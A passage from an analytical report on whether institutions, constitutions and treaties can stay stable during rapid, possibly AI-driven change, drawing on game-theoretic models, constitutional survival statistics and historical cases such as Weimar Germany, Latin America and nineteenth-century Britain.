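Faster interaction therefore shortens the life of a convention, and greater accuracy lengthens it. Accuracy has the stronger effect because the error rate enters the formula to the fourth power. Reducing errors by a factor of less than six offsets a thousandfold increase in speed. If nothing else mattered, replacing forgetful officials with reliable machines would make conventions nearly permanent.

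The result depends heavily on the assumption that exactly four particular players must err, and that they do so independently.

| What it takes to tip the convention | Chance of error | Average life at 1,000 rounds a year |
|---|---|---|
| All four powers err independently | 0.05 | 160 years |
| All four powers err independently | 0.005 | 1.6 million years |
| Any four of eight powers err independently | 0.05 | 2.7 years |
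| All four powers always err together | 0.05 | 1 week |
| All four powers always err together | 0.005 | 10 weeks |

The convention fails much sooner with eight powers because seventy different groups of four could tip it. The last two rows matter more for AI. If all four powers used copies of the same AI model, a flaw that made one of them forget might make them all forget. The convention would then be only as reliable as a single player, and a tenfold improvement in accuracy would make it last only ten times as long. People who break a convention deliberately are also likely to act together, so the assumption of independence suits accidents better than rebellions.

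Young's main result concerns which convention a group will follow in the long run. Suppose the powers could also follow a rival convention of keeping tests secret, and that three coinciding errors are enough to end it. At an error rate of 5 per cent, secrecy lasts 8,000 rounds on average and warning lasts 160,000, so the powers warn one another about 95 per cent of the time. If errors are ten times rarer, they do so 99.5 per cent of the time. A convention is *stochastically stable* if it still prevails in the long run when mistakes become extremely rare. A typical game has only one such convention, and Young proves a general theorem for finding it.

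In the long run, the powers mostly follow the convention that is harder to tip, whichever one they started with. This conflicts with the idea that the founding choice matters most. At one round a year, a bad start could last 8,000 years, so the founding choice is what would matter to anyone alive. At a thousand rounds a year, it would last about eight years. An intelligence explosion could therefore make founding choices less important by making rounds more frequent, as long as the game itself stayed the same.

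The calculated life of 1.6 million years depends on the players facing the same payoffs throughout, so it is not much use if the payoffs soon change. An intelligence explosion would probably keep changing what states gain from warning each other or staying silent. A new weapon that rewarded secrecy might reduce the number of errors needed to upset the convention from four to one, or give every power a reason to abandon it deliberately.

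### Fear of losing power

Young's players respond to the past and don't plan ahead. *Political Economy in a Changing World* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2015) models players who care about the whole future, including who will hold power after the next upheaval. This concern affects which reforms they are willing to make today.

In the model, groups and possible institutional arrangements can each be ordered from left to right. Each arrangement determines who has the power to change it. In every period, a shock may first change what the groups want or how much power they have. Whoever holds power under the current arrangement then chooses whether to keep it. Groups further to the right gain more when the arrangement moves to the right, and such a move never shifts power to the left.

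Acemoglu and colleagues assume that only a finite number of shocks can ever hit a society. They prove that after each shock, society keeps moving in one direction or stays where it is until the next one, and that it eventually settles. Where it settles depends on exactly when the shocks arrive. Because the environment is stable after the last shock, the theorem shows that institutions settle once the upheavals are over, not that they can settle during rapid change.

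They also consider an infinite series of possible shocks. They prove that an equilibrium exists in this case, meaning a consistent set of choices from which no sufficiently powerful group wants to depart, but they don't prove that society ever settles. If power passes back and forth between two groups every year, and each wants a different arrangement, they may keep replacing each other's institutions forever. However, the model also allows irreversible moves. A group that expected to lose power next year would have a strong reason to make such a move while it still could, so continual change could itself lead a group to try to make its preferred arrangement permanent.

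Another result is that the effect of a shock can depend on when it arrives. If a country is gradually becoming more democratic, an early shock may reverse the process. But once the country has reached a sufficiently democratic constitution, the same shock can't push it back and may even make it more democratic. The theorem requires that the shock leave payoffs and power unchanged under that constitution and every less democratic one. Nobody with the power to move the country back wanted to do so before the shock, and the shock gives them no new reason to. An intelligence explosion might well violate this condition. If AI made it easier to govern without the public's cooperation, rulers who had preferred democracy might change their minds.

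The main worked example is Russia before 1917, with three groups: the tsar, the moderates and the Bolsheviks. Five arrangements are possible: the tsar rules alone; the tsar and the moderates shut out the Bolsheviks; all three take part, and the moderates decide because they are in the middle; the moderates and the Bolsheviks shut out the tsar; or the Bolsheviks rule alone. Each group wants policy close to its ideal, and every group loses something from repression.

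If the Bolsheviks have no chance of seizing power, the moderates never start repressing anyone, because they already decide policy and repression would only make them worse off. But if the Bolsheviks might seize power, and this is more likely the further left the current arrangement is, the moderates may repress the Bolsheviks in advance, even though present policy suits them. They are more willing to do this if they expect harsh repression under the Bolsheviks.

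Fear of upheaval can encourage reform as well as prevent it. The tsar may be more willing to give the moderates political rights when the Bolsheviks are stronger. He worries that the moderates will use their new power to ally with the Bolsheviks against him, and a stronger Bolshevik party can make that alliance less likely. Acemoglu and colleagues can therefore say how expected shocks affect reform in a given case, but not that they always encourage or discourage it.

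They have a more precise result about reforms whose value is uncertain. A group in power can try a reform, or it can wait and perhaps learn its value from another country's experience. If it tries the reform, it may lose control to a group that wants to keep the reform even if it fails. The group will try it only if

*Y* > (1 − β + β*w*)(1 − β + β*q*) / (1 − β)

*Y* is the probability that the reform succeeds times the expected gain if it does, divided by the probability that it fails times the expected loss if it does. The discount factor β is how much the group values a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now. *w* is the chance each period of learning the reform's value without trying it, and *q* is the chance of losing control by trying it.

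If β is 0.9, *w* is 0.1 and the group is sure to keep control, *Y* only has to exceed 0.19. The group can undo a failed reform after one period but keep a successful one indefinitely, so it will take a gamble that looks bad over a single period. The threshold rises to 1.05 if the group has an even chance of losing control, and to about 3 if the chance of learning by waiting is also 0.5 a period. An intelligence explosion could plausibly raise both the chance of losing control and the chance of learning by waiting, so governments might become reluctant to try new institutions when they most needed them.

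Reforms that could go very badly are an exception. If failure would be so bad that even the newly powerful group would want to reverse the reform, the original group does not have to worry about losing control. A reform with a moderate downside can therefore be harder to adopt than one with a small or terrible downside.

The model assumes that political conflict has a single dimension, which suits left and right better than relations between several military powers. A more serious problem for the present question is that society gets to respond after the shock in every period, though Acemoglu and colleagues allow versions where it can move only one step at a time. Institutions in the model may be bad or repressive, but slow talks don't make them outdated.

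### Institutions that fall behind

In most models of tipping points, either conditions cross a threshold and the old equilibrium disappears, as when Genoa became too rich for deterrence to work, or random disturbances push the system out of an equilibrium that still exists, as in Young's model. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes another possibility, *rate-induced tipping*, in which the equilibrium exists throughout but moves too fast for the system to follow.

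Their simplest example is

d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + λ)² − μ, where λ rises at a constant rate *r* and μ is a fixed positive number.

The model was developed with the climate in mind, but a treaty on military AI can also illustrate it. Let *x* be the treaty's cap on computing power, on a suitable scale, and let λ be the efficiency of AI research. As researchers learn to do more with less computing power, the cap has to come down to restrain them as much as before. Let μ represent how strongly the signatories correct a cap that is at the wrong level.

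If research stopped becoming more efficient, the cap could rest at two levels. The lower level, −λ − √μ, is stable because the signatories bring a cap that is slightly too loose or too tight back towards it. The upper level, −λ + √μ, is unstable. If the cap is looser than this, each state sees that the treaty isn't restraining its rivals and demands more for itself, so the cap keeps rising and the treaty fails. The treaty is safe as long as the cap stays below the upper level.

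When λ rises, both levels move down at speed *r*. To see whether the cap keeps up, let *y* = *x* + λ, which is the position of the cap relative to the two moving levels. Then

d*y*/d*t* = d*x*/d*t* + d*λ*/d*t* = *y*² − μ + *r* = *y*² − (μ − *r*)

If *r* is less than μ, *y* settles at −√(μ − *r*). The cap follows its moving equilibrium down but is always too loose by √μ − √(μ − *r*). If *r* is greater than μ, the right-hand side is positive for every *y*, so *y* rises without limit and the treaty fails. A stable level for the cap exists at every moment, but the signatories never reach it.

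The table shows what happens if μ is 1 and the cap starts at its stable level.

| Rate of change, *r* | Result | Lag behind the stable level | Time within which change must stop for the treaty to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The treaty holds | 0.29 | No limit |
| 0.9 | The treaty holds | 0.68 | No limit |
| 1.1 | The treaty fails | Grows without limit | 8.0 |
| 2 | The treaty fails | Grows without limit | 1.6 |
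| 5 | The treaty fails | Grows without limit | 0.5 |

The last column matters because an intelligence explosion might be short. Even if research improves too fast for the treaty to keep up, the treaty recovers if the improvement stops before the cap passes the unstable level. When the rate of improvement is just above the critical rate, the cap takes a long time to pass that level, so observers could easily mistake a failing treaty for one that is a bit behind.

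The critical rate also depends on the starting point, and is 0.75 instead of 1 if the cap starts half a unit above the midpoint between the two levels. Ashwin and colleagues also found a sharp boundary in a simple model of the Earth's temperature. The temperature returned to its equilibrium when the rate of change was 0.18 a year, but ran away at 0.19.

They derive a more general rule for systems that return to equilibrium at a steady proportional rate. Such a system lags behind its moving equilibrium by the equilibrium's speed multiplied by the system's recovery time, and it tips when the lag exceeds its margin of safety. If states take two years to correct a cap, the cap will be about two years out of date, which may be tolerable at the present pace of research. If research becomes ten times faster, the cap will be as outdated as a twenty-year-old cap would be today. The rule can be too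 optimistic, because the pull back to equilibrium may weaken as the system moves away from it. In the treaty example, the rule gives a critical rate of 4μ, when the true rate is μ.

If AI speeds up the correction of the cap as much as it speeds up research, the treaty is no more likely to fail. Multiplying both rates by ten turns the condition *r* < μ into 10*r* < 10μ, which is the same condition. Capoccia and Kelemen's score also stays the same when everything speeds up equally.

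Ashwin and colleagues point out that fast change can sometimes preserve an equilibrium that slow change would destroy, because the system passes through the dangerous conditions before it has time to tip. For example, a surprise attack might look attractive at one stage of AI development, before better defences make it pointless. A treaty might survive this stage if the stage lasted a month, but not if it lasted ten years.

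Ashwin and colleagues mention economics and the social sciences as possible applications but don't attempt one. It is unclear how anyone would measure μ for a treaty, and politicians, unlike a climate, can notice that they are falling behind and change how they negotiate. Still, a treaty can fail in this way even if there are always terms that every signatory would accept, and none of the other models captures this.

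### When everything speeds up

The results of these models depend mostly on how fast conditions change relative to how fast people and institutions adjust. If AI made research, inspection, bargaining and shifts of power all ten times faster, the cap on computing power would follow research as well as before. An arrangement like Genoa's would go through the same stages and fail in a tenth of the time. A convention that tips by accident would last for the same number of rounds, and so for a tenth as many years.

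But people's patience would not change. If a group values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's, it values benefits a tenth of a year away at about 99 per cent. In Acemoglu and colleagues' reform example, if each period lasts a tenth of a year but the chance of losing control is still one half and the chance of learning by waiting is still 0.1, *Y* has to exceed about 5.3 instead of 1.05. Waiting for information now delays benefits only briefly, while a loss of power may still be permanent. So even a perfectly uniform speed-up could make governments more cautious about reform.

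An uneven speedup seems more likely than a uniform one. AI systems that help states monitor and amend treaties would reduce the risk that research advances faster than negotiation. If those systems are also accurate and their errors are independent, conventions could become much more durable despite the faster pace.

None of these works fits its model to an AI-driven economy, and the numbers in the treaty examples are illustrations, not estimates. To predict whether a real treaty would last, one would need to know how long states take to revise it and how outdated it can become before a state leaves. The models do support the view that institutions can settle while change continues if people adjust them fast enough and the institutions don't undermine themselves as Genoa's did.

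## Statistics on how long institutions last and whether fast growth shortens their lives

National constitutions have known start dates and usually known end dates, so their lifespans are easier to measure than those of most institutions. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to record every constitution adopted since 1789 by any independent state except the United Kingdom. They found 792, of which 192 were still in force in 2006.

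A document counted as a constitution if its title was "constitution", "basic law" or something similar, if its provisions made it the country's highest law, or if it set up or suspended a legislature or an executive. A constitution ended when a government formally suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's amendment procedure. Any change that followed the procedure counted as an amendment, however large.

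This rule sometimes gives odd results. South Korea has completely overhauled its constitution several times by amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and announced a new constitution. In most cases, though, replacement changed much more than amendment did, but it usually still kept a good deal of the old rules. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one before it, and 0.98 between an amended constitution and its earlier text.

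### How long constitutions last

About 7 per cent of constitutions last less than two years, half have ended by 18 years, and only 19 per cent reach 50. They last an average of 32 years in western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), a later book from the same project, gives a median of 19 years. The publisher's description of the book gives nine, which is probably a misprint, since 19 is close to the earlier result. The Local reports a count by Ginsburg and Melton in which only 14 of 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years.

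These paths are short by the standards of critical-juncture theory. If a country spends two years writing a constitution that lasts nineteen, its temporal leverage (the duration of the path divided by that of the juncture) is 9.5, about the same as that of a ten-year juncture followed by a century of stability. But a constitution is only one institution, and it can end without a change in who holds power. Elkins and colleagues found that about half of transitions to democracy and a third of transitions to authoritarian rule had a new constitution within three years. The Dominican Republic has written 29 constitutions since 1844, and its government remained authoritarian through most of those changes.

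### What kills them and what protects them

The *hazard rate* is the chance that an existing institution will end in the next year. Elkins and colleagues used 12,454 country-years of data from 185 countries to estimate how events and design features raise or lower it.

A coup multiplied a constitution's hazard rate by 2.2 in the year it happened and the two years after. Defeat in war multiplied it by 1.5. Each new constitution that a neighbouring country had adopted in the previous five years raised the rate by about 12 per cent, so constitutional change seems to spread across borders. Democratic transitions had no clear effect once the model included the other risks.

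Two design features made a large difference. If a court could review laws against the constitution, the hazard rate was 43 per cent lower. Ease of amendment mattered even more. An easily amended constitution had a 70 per cent chance of reaching fifty, while one that was hard to amend had a 13 per cent chance. (These figures are for constitutions one standard deviation above and below the average ease of amendment.)

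Elkins and colleagues explain this by considering what a president can do when he wants more power than the constitution allows. If he can amend the constitution or get a court to reinterpret it, he has less reason to throw it out. In the 1990s, several Latin American presidents got past term limits by amending their constitutions, which survived.

This finding follows partly from how a constitution's death is defined. When amendment is easy, a government that wants different rules will amend the constitution rather than replace it, and Elkins and colleagues will record no death. A military AI treaty with an easy amendment procedure might therefore last much longer on paper while its signatories changed most of what it required. Countries with less bitter politics may also be more willing to write flexible constitutions and give power to courts, in which case some of the apparent protection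 comes from the politics.

None of these estimates directly measures the effect of rapid change, because the risks in the model include neither economic growth nor technical change. Elkins and colleagues think a rigid constitution that suits a society at the start may do well if technology changes slowly but badly if change is rapid. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. A treaty written in the first year of an intelligence explosion could become just as dated much sooner.

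### Why fast growth might destabilise politics

Olson (1963), in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, argued that fast economic growth makes poor countries less stable, mainly because it changes people's economic positions before their political ones. Some people become rich but still have no status or influence, while others lose the status they had. Both groups have weaker ties to the class, family or guild that used to keep them loyal to the existing order. Growth also moves people into cities, where protests are easier to organise. American officials in the early 1960s, however, commonly believed that growth made poor countries more stable, and they gave foreign aid partly for that reason.

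Olson thought many people could become poorer while a country's economy grew. Suppose four households earn 10 units each and a fifth earns 60. If growth raises the fifth household's income to 88 but the others' incomes fall to 8 each, average income rises by 20 per cent and the median falls by 20 per cent. Fast growth also requires heavy investment, which leaves less for people to consume, and it often comes with inflation that outpaces wages.

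Olson collected examples, such as Russia before 1917 and Cuba before Castro, but did not test how often fast growth had occurred without instability. He also wrote that it would be absurd to explain instability by growth alone. *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), an American Interest essay on his article, gives two important counterexamples, Japan and West Germany after 1945, which grew very fast and were stable. The essay attributes their stability to clear rules, which the Allies had largely imposed in both countries. If that is right, institutions can settle during fast growth, though in these cases the process began with a military occupation.

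Samuel Huntington's *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) separates two kinds of change that Olson had treated together. *Social mobilisation* is the process by which schooling, mass media and the move to cities break people's old attachments and raise their hopes. *Economic development* increases a society's ability to satisfy those hopes. Huntington connects them in three ratios:

social frustration = social mobilisation / economic development

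political participation = social frustration / opportunities for people to get ahead

political instability = political participation / strength of political institutions

Nobody can measure most of these quantities, but the ratios make the structure of the argument clear. In them, economic growth reduces instability. Instability comes from hopes that rise faster than incomes, in countries whose parties and legislatures are too weak to deal with the resulting demands. If hopes, incomes, opportunities and institutions all developed ten times faster in the same proportions, instability would be no greater. The models in the previous section gave similar results when everything sped up together.

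Huntington's figures fit this distinction fairly well. Across 53 countries, faster growth went with fewer deaths from political violence (a correlation of −0.43). None of the seven countries that grew by 6 per cent a year or more had over ten deaths per million people between 1950 and 1962, while five of the six that grew by less than 1 per cent did. But Huntington noticed that rich countries were both more stable and faster growing at the time, which could explain the whole correlation. Among 34 poorer countries, the correlation almost disappeared (−0.07).

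The spread of schooling gave a different result. Countries with more children in primary school had fewer revolutions (a correlation of −0.84 across 66 countries), but countries where enrolment was rising faster were less stable (0.61 across 70). Huntington concluded that modernity brings stability but modernizing brings instability. These correlations can't establish that, because enrolment could rise fastest where few children had been in school, and such countries were likely to be poor and unstable for other reasons. But they do show why economic growth may be a bad measure of how fast a society is changing.

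### Growth and the breakdown of regimes

The later *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) uses far more data, covering more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and colonies between 1789 and 2016. It defines a *regime* as the formal or informal rules that are essential for selecting leaders and keeping them in power. A regime therefore survives a change of government after a fair election, but can end when a coup replaces one junta with another.

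They then tested whether economic growth in one year predicts a breakdown in the next, allowing for income, population, the level of democracy and the age of the regime. The table converts their estimates into the effect of growing five percentage points faster. (This assumes that they measured growth in percentage points, as the size of the estimates suggests.)

| Breakdowns covered | Change in the odds of breakdown | Statistically significant at 5 per cent? |
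|---|---|---|
| All, 1789–2014 | −7% | Yes |
| All, 1789–2014, allowing for fixed differences between countries | −6% | Yes |
| All, 1946–2013 | −19% | Yes |
| All, 1798–1881 | −1% | No |
| All, 1881–1913 | −4% | No |
| All, 1913–1995 | −7% | Yes |
| All, 1995–2014 | −10% | No |
| Coups | −4% | Yes |
| Popular uprisings | −7% | Yes |
| Wars between states | −7% | No, narrowly |
| Changes guided by the rulers | +5% | No, narrowly |

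Faster growth seems to protect regimes slightly. For a regime with a 5 per cent chance of breaking down next year, five extra percentage points of growth would reduce that chance to about 4.7 per cent on the estimate for the whole period, or 4.1 per cent on the postwar estimate. The protection is against coups and uprisings. Growth doesn't appear to stop rulers from changing the rules themselves, and there is weak evidence that it makes such changes, which include liberalisation and other reforms, more likely. There is no sign of an effect before 1881.

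These results count against the simple claim that growth topples governments, but they are a poor test of Olson's argument. Djuve and colleagues mainly use growth to identify economic crises, and they fit a single straight line to the whole range from slump to boom. Suppose the risk of breakdown is 5 per cent when the economy is flat, 15 per cent when it shrinks by a tenth and 7 per cent when it grows by a tenth. A straight line fitted to these points slopes downwards, so growth looks protective even though the boom is more dangerous than no growth. Djuve and colleagues allowed for a curve for democracy, and found that regimes in the middle of the scale are the most fragile, but they didn't allow for one for growth.

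A test that looks one year ahead would also mostly miss Olson's mechanism. A slump can bring people onto the streets within a year, but it may take decades for a new middle class to become rich, notice that it has no political influence and do something about it.

Some of the association may also arise because institutions affect growth. Imam and Temple (2023), in *Political Institutions and Output Collapses*, studied how countries move between growth and collapse from one five-year period to the next. They found that growth is more likely to last under democracy and that collapses last longer under autocracy. A failing regime could also scare off investors before it falls, in which case slow growth would be a symptom of the coming breakdown.

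### Does the hazard follow the calendar or technology?

If the median constitution lasts 19 years and the hazard rate is constant, about 3.6 per cent of surviving constitutions end each year, because 0.964^19 is about a half. A constant rate is a reasonable approximation, since it implies that 7 per cent of constitutions end within two years and 16 per cent reach fifty, close to the 7 and 19 per cent that Elkins and colleagues found.

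The hazard rate changes with age. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes a passage from their book in which the rate rises to about 2.7 per cent at age fifteen and falls to 2 per cent by fifty. A rate that never exceeded 2.7 per cent would give a median of more than 25 years, which doesn't fit a median of 19, so 3.6 per cent is best treated as a rough estimate.

Some forecasters take seriously the possibility that AI will compress a century of technical change into a decade. If constitutions end because technology makes them obsolete, each calendar year would then carry ten years' worth of risk. Their median lifespan would fall from 19 years to 1.9, and the chance of one ending in any given year would rise to about 31 per cent. But if they end for reasons tied to calendar time, such as presidents reaching the end of their terms or generations replacing one another, the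 median would stay at 19 years.

The truth could be a mixture of these two extremes. If a share *s* of the hazard scales with the pace of technical change and the rest is fixed per calendar year, the median life during the fast decade is 19/(1 + 9*s*) years.

| Share of the hazard that follows technical change | Median life | Chance that a new constitution survives the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 years | 69% |
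| 10% | 10 years | 50% |
| 25% | 5.8 years | 31% |
| 50% | 3.5 years | 13% |
| 100% | 1.9 years | 3% |

If technological change accounts for only a tenth of the ordinary risk that an institution will end, making that change ten times faster nearly halves the median life of institutions.

The growth estimates of Djuve and colleagues are little help in finding the share. They compare years of high growth with years of low growth, and a year of 8 per cent growth in a poor country may involve no technology that is new to the world. Comparing long periods is more useful. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions lasted 21 years on average up to the First World War and 12 years afterwards. More coups and new states do not fully explain the fall, because the hazard rate after 1945 was still 1.7 times the rate before 1919 when the model included the study's other risk factors.

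The political scientist Karl Deutsch, cited by Huntington, estimated that the main indicators of social mobilisation in modernising countries changed by about 0.1 per cent a year in the nineteenth century and about 1 per cent a year in the twentieth. If a constitution's entire yearly risk of ending had also risen tenfold, the average life of a constitution would have fallen from 21 years to about two. It fell to 12, which roughly matches a tenfold rise in only about 8 per cent of the original risk. If the same share applied, a century of technical change in a decade would reduce the median life from 19 years to about 11.

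This calculation is crude. Deutsch's indicators measure social change, which need not keep pace with technology, and his estimate covers only some of the countries whose constitutions Elkins and colleagues counted. The Second World War and the end of the European overseas empires also fall in the later period. If those events shortened constitutional lives for reasons unrelated to the pace of social change, the true share is below 8 per cent. But courts and legislatures may have become better at adapting constitutions during the twentieth century, which could have hidden part of the effect of faster change.

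The record of political regimes is harder to reconcile with a risk of breakdown that depends on the pace of technological change. Djuve and colleagues found that the frequency of breakdowns shifted in 1798, 1881, 1913 and 1995, with two long turbulent periods, each followed by a calmer one. About a fifth of all regimes broke down in 1848, but only 1 to 5 per cent did so each year between 1880 and the First World War. Technology advanced quickly in both calm periods, with electric power spreading in the first and the internet in the second. A constant yearly risk would not have produced these waves either. Wars, revolutions and the collapse of empires explain the timing better, since they tend to affect many countries at once.

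The effect of an intelligence explosion on existing institutions may therefore depend mostly on whether it causes more shocks of this kind. If it led to a coup or a lost war every few years in countries that now go generations without one, constitutions there would probably fail much sooner. If it made many people richer without giving anyone a new way to seize power, there is little historical reason to expect constitutions to fail in large numbers.

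No country in any of these datasets has experienced a century of technical change in a decade. The faster of Deutsch's two rates is only about 1 per cent a year. The newer project *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* uses machine learning to forecast breakdowns over the next three years, but its model is trained on the same historical regimes and therefore on the same range of rates of change.

More data of this kind might not help. If real institutions are subject to rate-induced tipping, meaning they cope with change up to a critical rate but fail above it, two centuries of records from below that rate could show only a mild effect of speed and be of no use for estimating the critical rate.

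## Historical cases of repeated rupture, continuity and enforced stability

Averages over hundreds of constitutions show how often settlements fail. The histories of individual countries are more useful for understanding why one failure leads to another and how some rules outlast enormous changes around them. In Germany between 1918 and 1949, and in much of Latin America since independence, one set of rules followed another and none took hold. Britain kept its Parliament while it industrialised. In Japan, the Tokugawa shoguns enforced a single settlement for two and a half centuries.

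### Germany, 1918 to 1949

Michael Bernhard's *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* (2015) is about critical junctures that don't lead to a settled path. People choose between institutions, as path dependence theory says, but the regime they choose soon gives way to another, which is replaced in turn. Bernhard calls this *chronic instability*. His case is Germany from the fall of the Empire in 1918 to the founding of the Federal Republic in 1949.

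The German emperor abdicated in November 1918, as Germany lost the First World War, and an assembly at Weimar adopted a democratic constitution the following August. From 1930 the chancellors governed mostly by presidential decree, because they had no majority in parliament. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and was a dictator within months. The Allies destroyed his regime in 1945 and governed the country until 1949, when two German states replaced the occupation zones.

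Bernhard identifies three mechanisms that often contribute to chronic instability. External shocks are the most obvious. Germany had many, including two defeats in war, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, and the withdrawal of American loans after 1929.

Another mechanism is a change in the main political actors. The three parties behind the Weimar constitution won about three quarters of the vote in January 1919 but less than half in June 1920, and never regained their majority. The Nazis won under 3 per cent in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932. By then they and the Communists together held more than half the seats. Both wanted to end the republic, but could not have agreed on what should replace it.

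Bernhard's remaining mechanism is a mismatch between how a regime begins and the processes that would sustain it. The Weimar Republic seems to fit. Defeat and revolution created it, but its survival depended on army officers, judges and civil servants who had served the emperor, many of whom never accepted the new order. On Arthur's island, early support attracts more support, whereas the republic had its widest support at the start and then lost it. A treaty on military AI could have the same flaw if states signed it in alarm, because once the alarm faded, its survival would depend on the armies and companies it restrained.

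Much of German law survived the changes of regime. The civil code of 1900 and the public health and pension insurance of the 1880s stayed in force throughout, though the Nazis rewrote parts of the code. Everyday law lasted while constitutions changed, which is the reverse of a treaty whose charter stays fixed while its everyday rules change.

The instability also ended, at least in the west, though an observer in 1948 who extrapolated from the previous thirty years would have expected another collapse. The Federal Republic's constitution lets parliament remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, and it puts some principles beyond amendment. It has lasted through more than sixty amendments and the absorption of East Germany. But West Germany also had fast economic growth and foreign armies stationed there, so it is hard to say how much the constitution's design contributed.

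### Serial replacement in Latin America

Each German regime fell in a different kind of crisis, but in parts of Latin America replacing the rules became routine. Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo call this *serial replacement*, in which governments replace rules wholesale and no version settles into an equilibrium. Their *Lessons from Latin America* (2013) lists several causes, including unstable regimes, social inequality, hasty design and a frequent mismatch between the people who write the rules and those who hold real power.

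*Understanding Institutional Weakness* (Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo, 2019) reports that Ecuador made fourteen major electoral reforms between 1980 and 2015, nearly two for each elected president. Venezuela used thirteen electoral laws between 1958 and 1998. Some changes went back and forth. The Dominican Republic banned the immediate re-election of presidents in 1994, allowed two terms in 2002, restored the ban in 2009 and allowed two terms again in 2015.

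Their explanation compares three costs. People who dislike a rule can obey it at cost *S*, break it at cost *V*, or change it at cost *C*. The rule is strong if *V* and *C* are both higher than *S*. If *C* is the lowest of the three, people replace the rule. A shock can raise *S* suddenly, as when a commodity boom makes a president popular and so raises his cost of obeying a term limit. *C* can fall because the rule's defenders have gone. Established progressive parties and a powerful indigenous movement helped design Ecuador's 1998 constitution, but the parties soon collapsed and the movement split. Rafael Correa won the presidency as an outsider in 2006 and called an assembly. His new party dominated the assembly, which wrote another constitution.

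*C* also depends on what people expect. In the loop that Levitsky and Murillo describe, few people invest in a rule they don't expect to last, so few defend it. Brinks and colleagues add that people invest instead in things that are useful under any rules, such as political connections, and they give two examples from Argentina. Governments there routinely violated supreme court judges' security of tenure, and Gretchen Helmke found that the judges tended to vote with the president early in his term and with his likely successor near the end. Alison Post found that domestic firms with local political ties often held on to infrastructure contracts better than multinationals with more money and longer horizons. Politicians similarly write electoral rules for immediate advantage, which gives their opponents a strong reason to replace those rules.

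Such expectations can be self-fulfilling. Suppose learning to work within a new rule takes 5 units of effort and brings 1 unit of benefit for each year the rule lasts. If most people learn it, they defend it, and its chance of ending is 5 per cent a year. It then lasts twenty years on average, so the effort is worthwhile. If hardly anyone learns it, the chance of ending is 50 per cent a year and the rule lasts two years on average, which is too short to justify the effort.

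Now suppose rapid technical change adds 20 percentage points to the yearly risk. The trusted rule's expected life falls from twenty years to four, which is too short to make learning it worthwhile. People stop investing, and the risk rises from 25 to 70 per cent. When technical change slows down, the risk falls only to 50 per cent, because nobody gains by being the first to invest. Brinks and colleagues, following Helmke, call this kind of cycle an *instability trap*.

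AI might also make rules easier to learn. If the effort required fell from 5 units to 1, even a rule that lasted two years would be worth learning. But people who had put so little effort into learning a rule might not fight to keep it.

Some institutions become strong faster than this account suggests. Colombia's Constitutional Court was strong almost as soon as it began work in 1992, although many scholars believed new courts need years to mature. Others last because governments don't enforce them. Mexico's constitution of 1917 guaranteed free elections and secure tenure for judges, but the ruling party routinely violated both for most of the twentieth century. Politicians relied instead on informal customs, such as letting each president choose his successor. Mexico later became democratic largely by starting to obey its constitution.

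Serial replacement may also be a symptom of deeper conflict. *Do Defective Institutions Explain the Gap* (The American Interest, 2006) argues that Latin America's instability probably stems from its social structure or political culture, because its social conflicts have been more severe than those of the United States and its formal institutions have been less able to contain them. If that is right, better-designed rules would help only a little. But Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo, in *The Politics of Institutional Weakness in Latin America*, argue that incentives to create and sustain weak institutions can also exist in industrialised democracies. Countries with less severe conflicts are therefore not necessarily safe from serial replacement.

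### Britain, 1760 to 1914

In 1760 most people in Britain lived in the countryside. By 1914 nearly four in five people in England and Wales lived in towns, and steam engines, railways and the telegraph had transformed how people worked and travelled. Over the same period Britain lost its American colonies, fought France for more than twenty years and faced Chartism, a mass movement that demanded votes for all men. In 1914 Parliament still consisted of the Crown, the Lords and the Commons, as it had in 1760.

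Almost everything else about Parliament had changed. Until the Reform Act of 1832, Manchester had no member of its own, while Old Sarum, a hill with hardly any residents, had two. The Act abolished many such seats and gave the vote to nearly one man in five in England and Wales. After further Acts in 1867 and 1884, about three in five men in the United Kingdom could vote, but no women could. In 1760 the central government mainly fought wars and raised money for them. By 1914 it also inspected factories, funded schools, paid old-age pensions and ran health insurance for workers.

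Power also shifted within Parliament. George III dismissed a government with a majority in the Commons in 1783, and the replacement he chose won the next election. William IV dismissed another in 1834 and had to take the same prime minister back within months. The Lords gave way on reform in 1832 after the king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them. A similar promise by George V in 1911 led them to accept an Act that ended their veto over most laws.

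Whether this was stability or slow replacement under an old name depends partly on how the two are distinguished. Brinks and colleagues count the extension of the suffrage in established democracies as adaptation. They see frequent returns to old rules and a series of reforms with opposite aims as signs of instability. *Replacing and Amending Constitutions* similarly distinguishes replacing a constitution from amending it, which adapts the law while preserving continuity. Britain meets both standards for stability, because its franchise reforms all went in the same direction and each was an ordinary Act of Parliament. Even the Act that weakened the Lords passed with their consent.

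But the rules for selecting leaders, which Djuve and colleagues use to identify a regime, changed a great deal. In 1760 the king and a few hundred landed families largely decided who governed, whereas by 1914 millions of voters did. On that definition, it is hard to call the two systems the same regime. Britain is better described as having slowly replaced its rules about who governed, using a lasting procedure for changing rules. The replacement continued well after 1914. Women first voted in 1918, and some people could vote more than once until Parliament abolished plural voting in 1948, according to The American Interest's *Globalization and Political Instability* (2016).

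A procedure that lasts is still worth having. British landowners lost control of the government over about eighty years, during which most kept their estates. A state that expected to lose its advantages under a treaty in this way would have less reason to break it than one that expected to lose everything at once.

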